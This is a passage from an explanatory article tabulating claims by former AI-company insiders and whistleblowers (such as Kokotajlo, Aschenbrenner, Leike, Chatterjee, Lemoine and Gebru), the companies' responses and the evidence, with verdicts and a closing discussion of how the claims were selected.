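The number of claims depends on how statements are divided. Coxon's statements could count as one warning or as four claims with different verdicts. The table below splits the main cases wherever their parts need different evidence.

| Claim | Company's answer | Best public evidence | Verdict |
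|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms threatened vested equity (Kokotajlo and others) | Admitted the provision, said it had never used it | Documents and Altman's admission | Confirmed |
| Altman knew about those terms | He says he did not | Conflicting statements | Disputed |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval (Kokotajlo) | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | The reversal and later testimony | Confirmed |
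| A security memo contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal | His concerns did not lead to it | His account of what OpenAI told him | Disputed |
| The leak charge against Aschenbrenner was a pretext | He leaked internal information | He admits sharing a document; the policy is not public | Disputed |
| OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang for their safety work | They mishandled sensitive information | Rival accounts of private meetings | Disputed |
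| OpenAI might use those dismissals to end its work with METR | It promised continued access | A pilot with METR and Redwood | Weakened |
| OpenAI might narrow outside evaluators' access | It promised continued access | None until the contract terms are known | Untested |
| Google had not shown that its chip method beat older ones (Chatterjee) | The outside tests were flawed | The San Diego group's tests | Strongly supported, still contested |
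| Google's claims about the method amounted to fraud (Chatterjee) | Baseless | Ambiguous internal emails | Disputed, with little support |
| Google dismissed Chatterjee illegally for alleging fraud | He behaved unprofessionally | A written warning that cites his fraud claims | Disputed |
| LaMDA was sentient (Lemoine) | Wholly unfounded | Transcripts with leading questions | Weakened |
| Google dismissed Gebru | She resigned | Emails from both sides | Disputed, but closer to a dismissal |
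| The Superalignment team was short of compute (Leike) | No denial | Leike's position and unnamed sources | Very likely, not confirmed |
| OpenAI broke its 20% pledge | The pledge covered safety work across the company | The 2023 announcement; no allocation record | Disputed; the answer is unrefuted |
| AGI was as likely as not by about 2027 (Kokotajlo) | None | His own later medians | Weakened |
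| AGI by 2027 (Aschenbrenner), or plausibly by September 2027 (Saunders) | None | None until the dates arrive | Untested |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone (Coxon) | Senior colleagues agreed | Their signed posts | Confirmed for senior safety staff at Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are acting irresponsibly (Coxon) | Amodei says going too slowly is also dangerous | OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack | Disputed |
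| AI could cause a catastrophe (Hinton, Saunders, Coxon) | Amodei largely agrees with Coxon | No direct test | Untested |

Chatterjee's technical claim and Leike's complaint don't fit the standard verdicts well, because the evidence supports both but doesn't confirm either.

This table doesn't show how often former insiders are right, because most of its claims were selected for having stayed unsettled or lost support. The three confirmed claims are there mainly for comparison. A different selection could just as easily have produced a table of confirmed claims, which wouldn't show this either.

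A fair estimate of how accurate former insiders were would require a list of every factual claim and forecast that people made on leaving these companies during a fixed period, including those that no newspaper reported. Someone would have to compile the list and decide how to split compound claims before knowing how any of them turned out.
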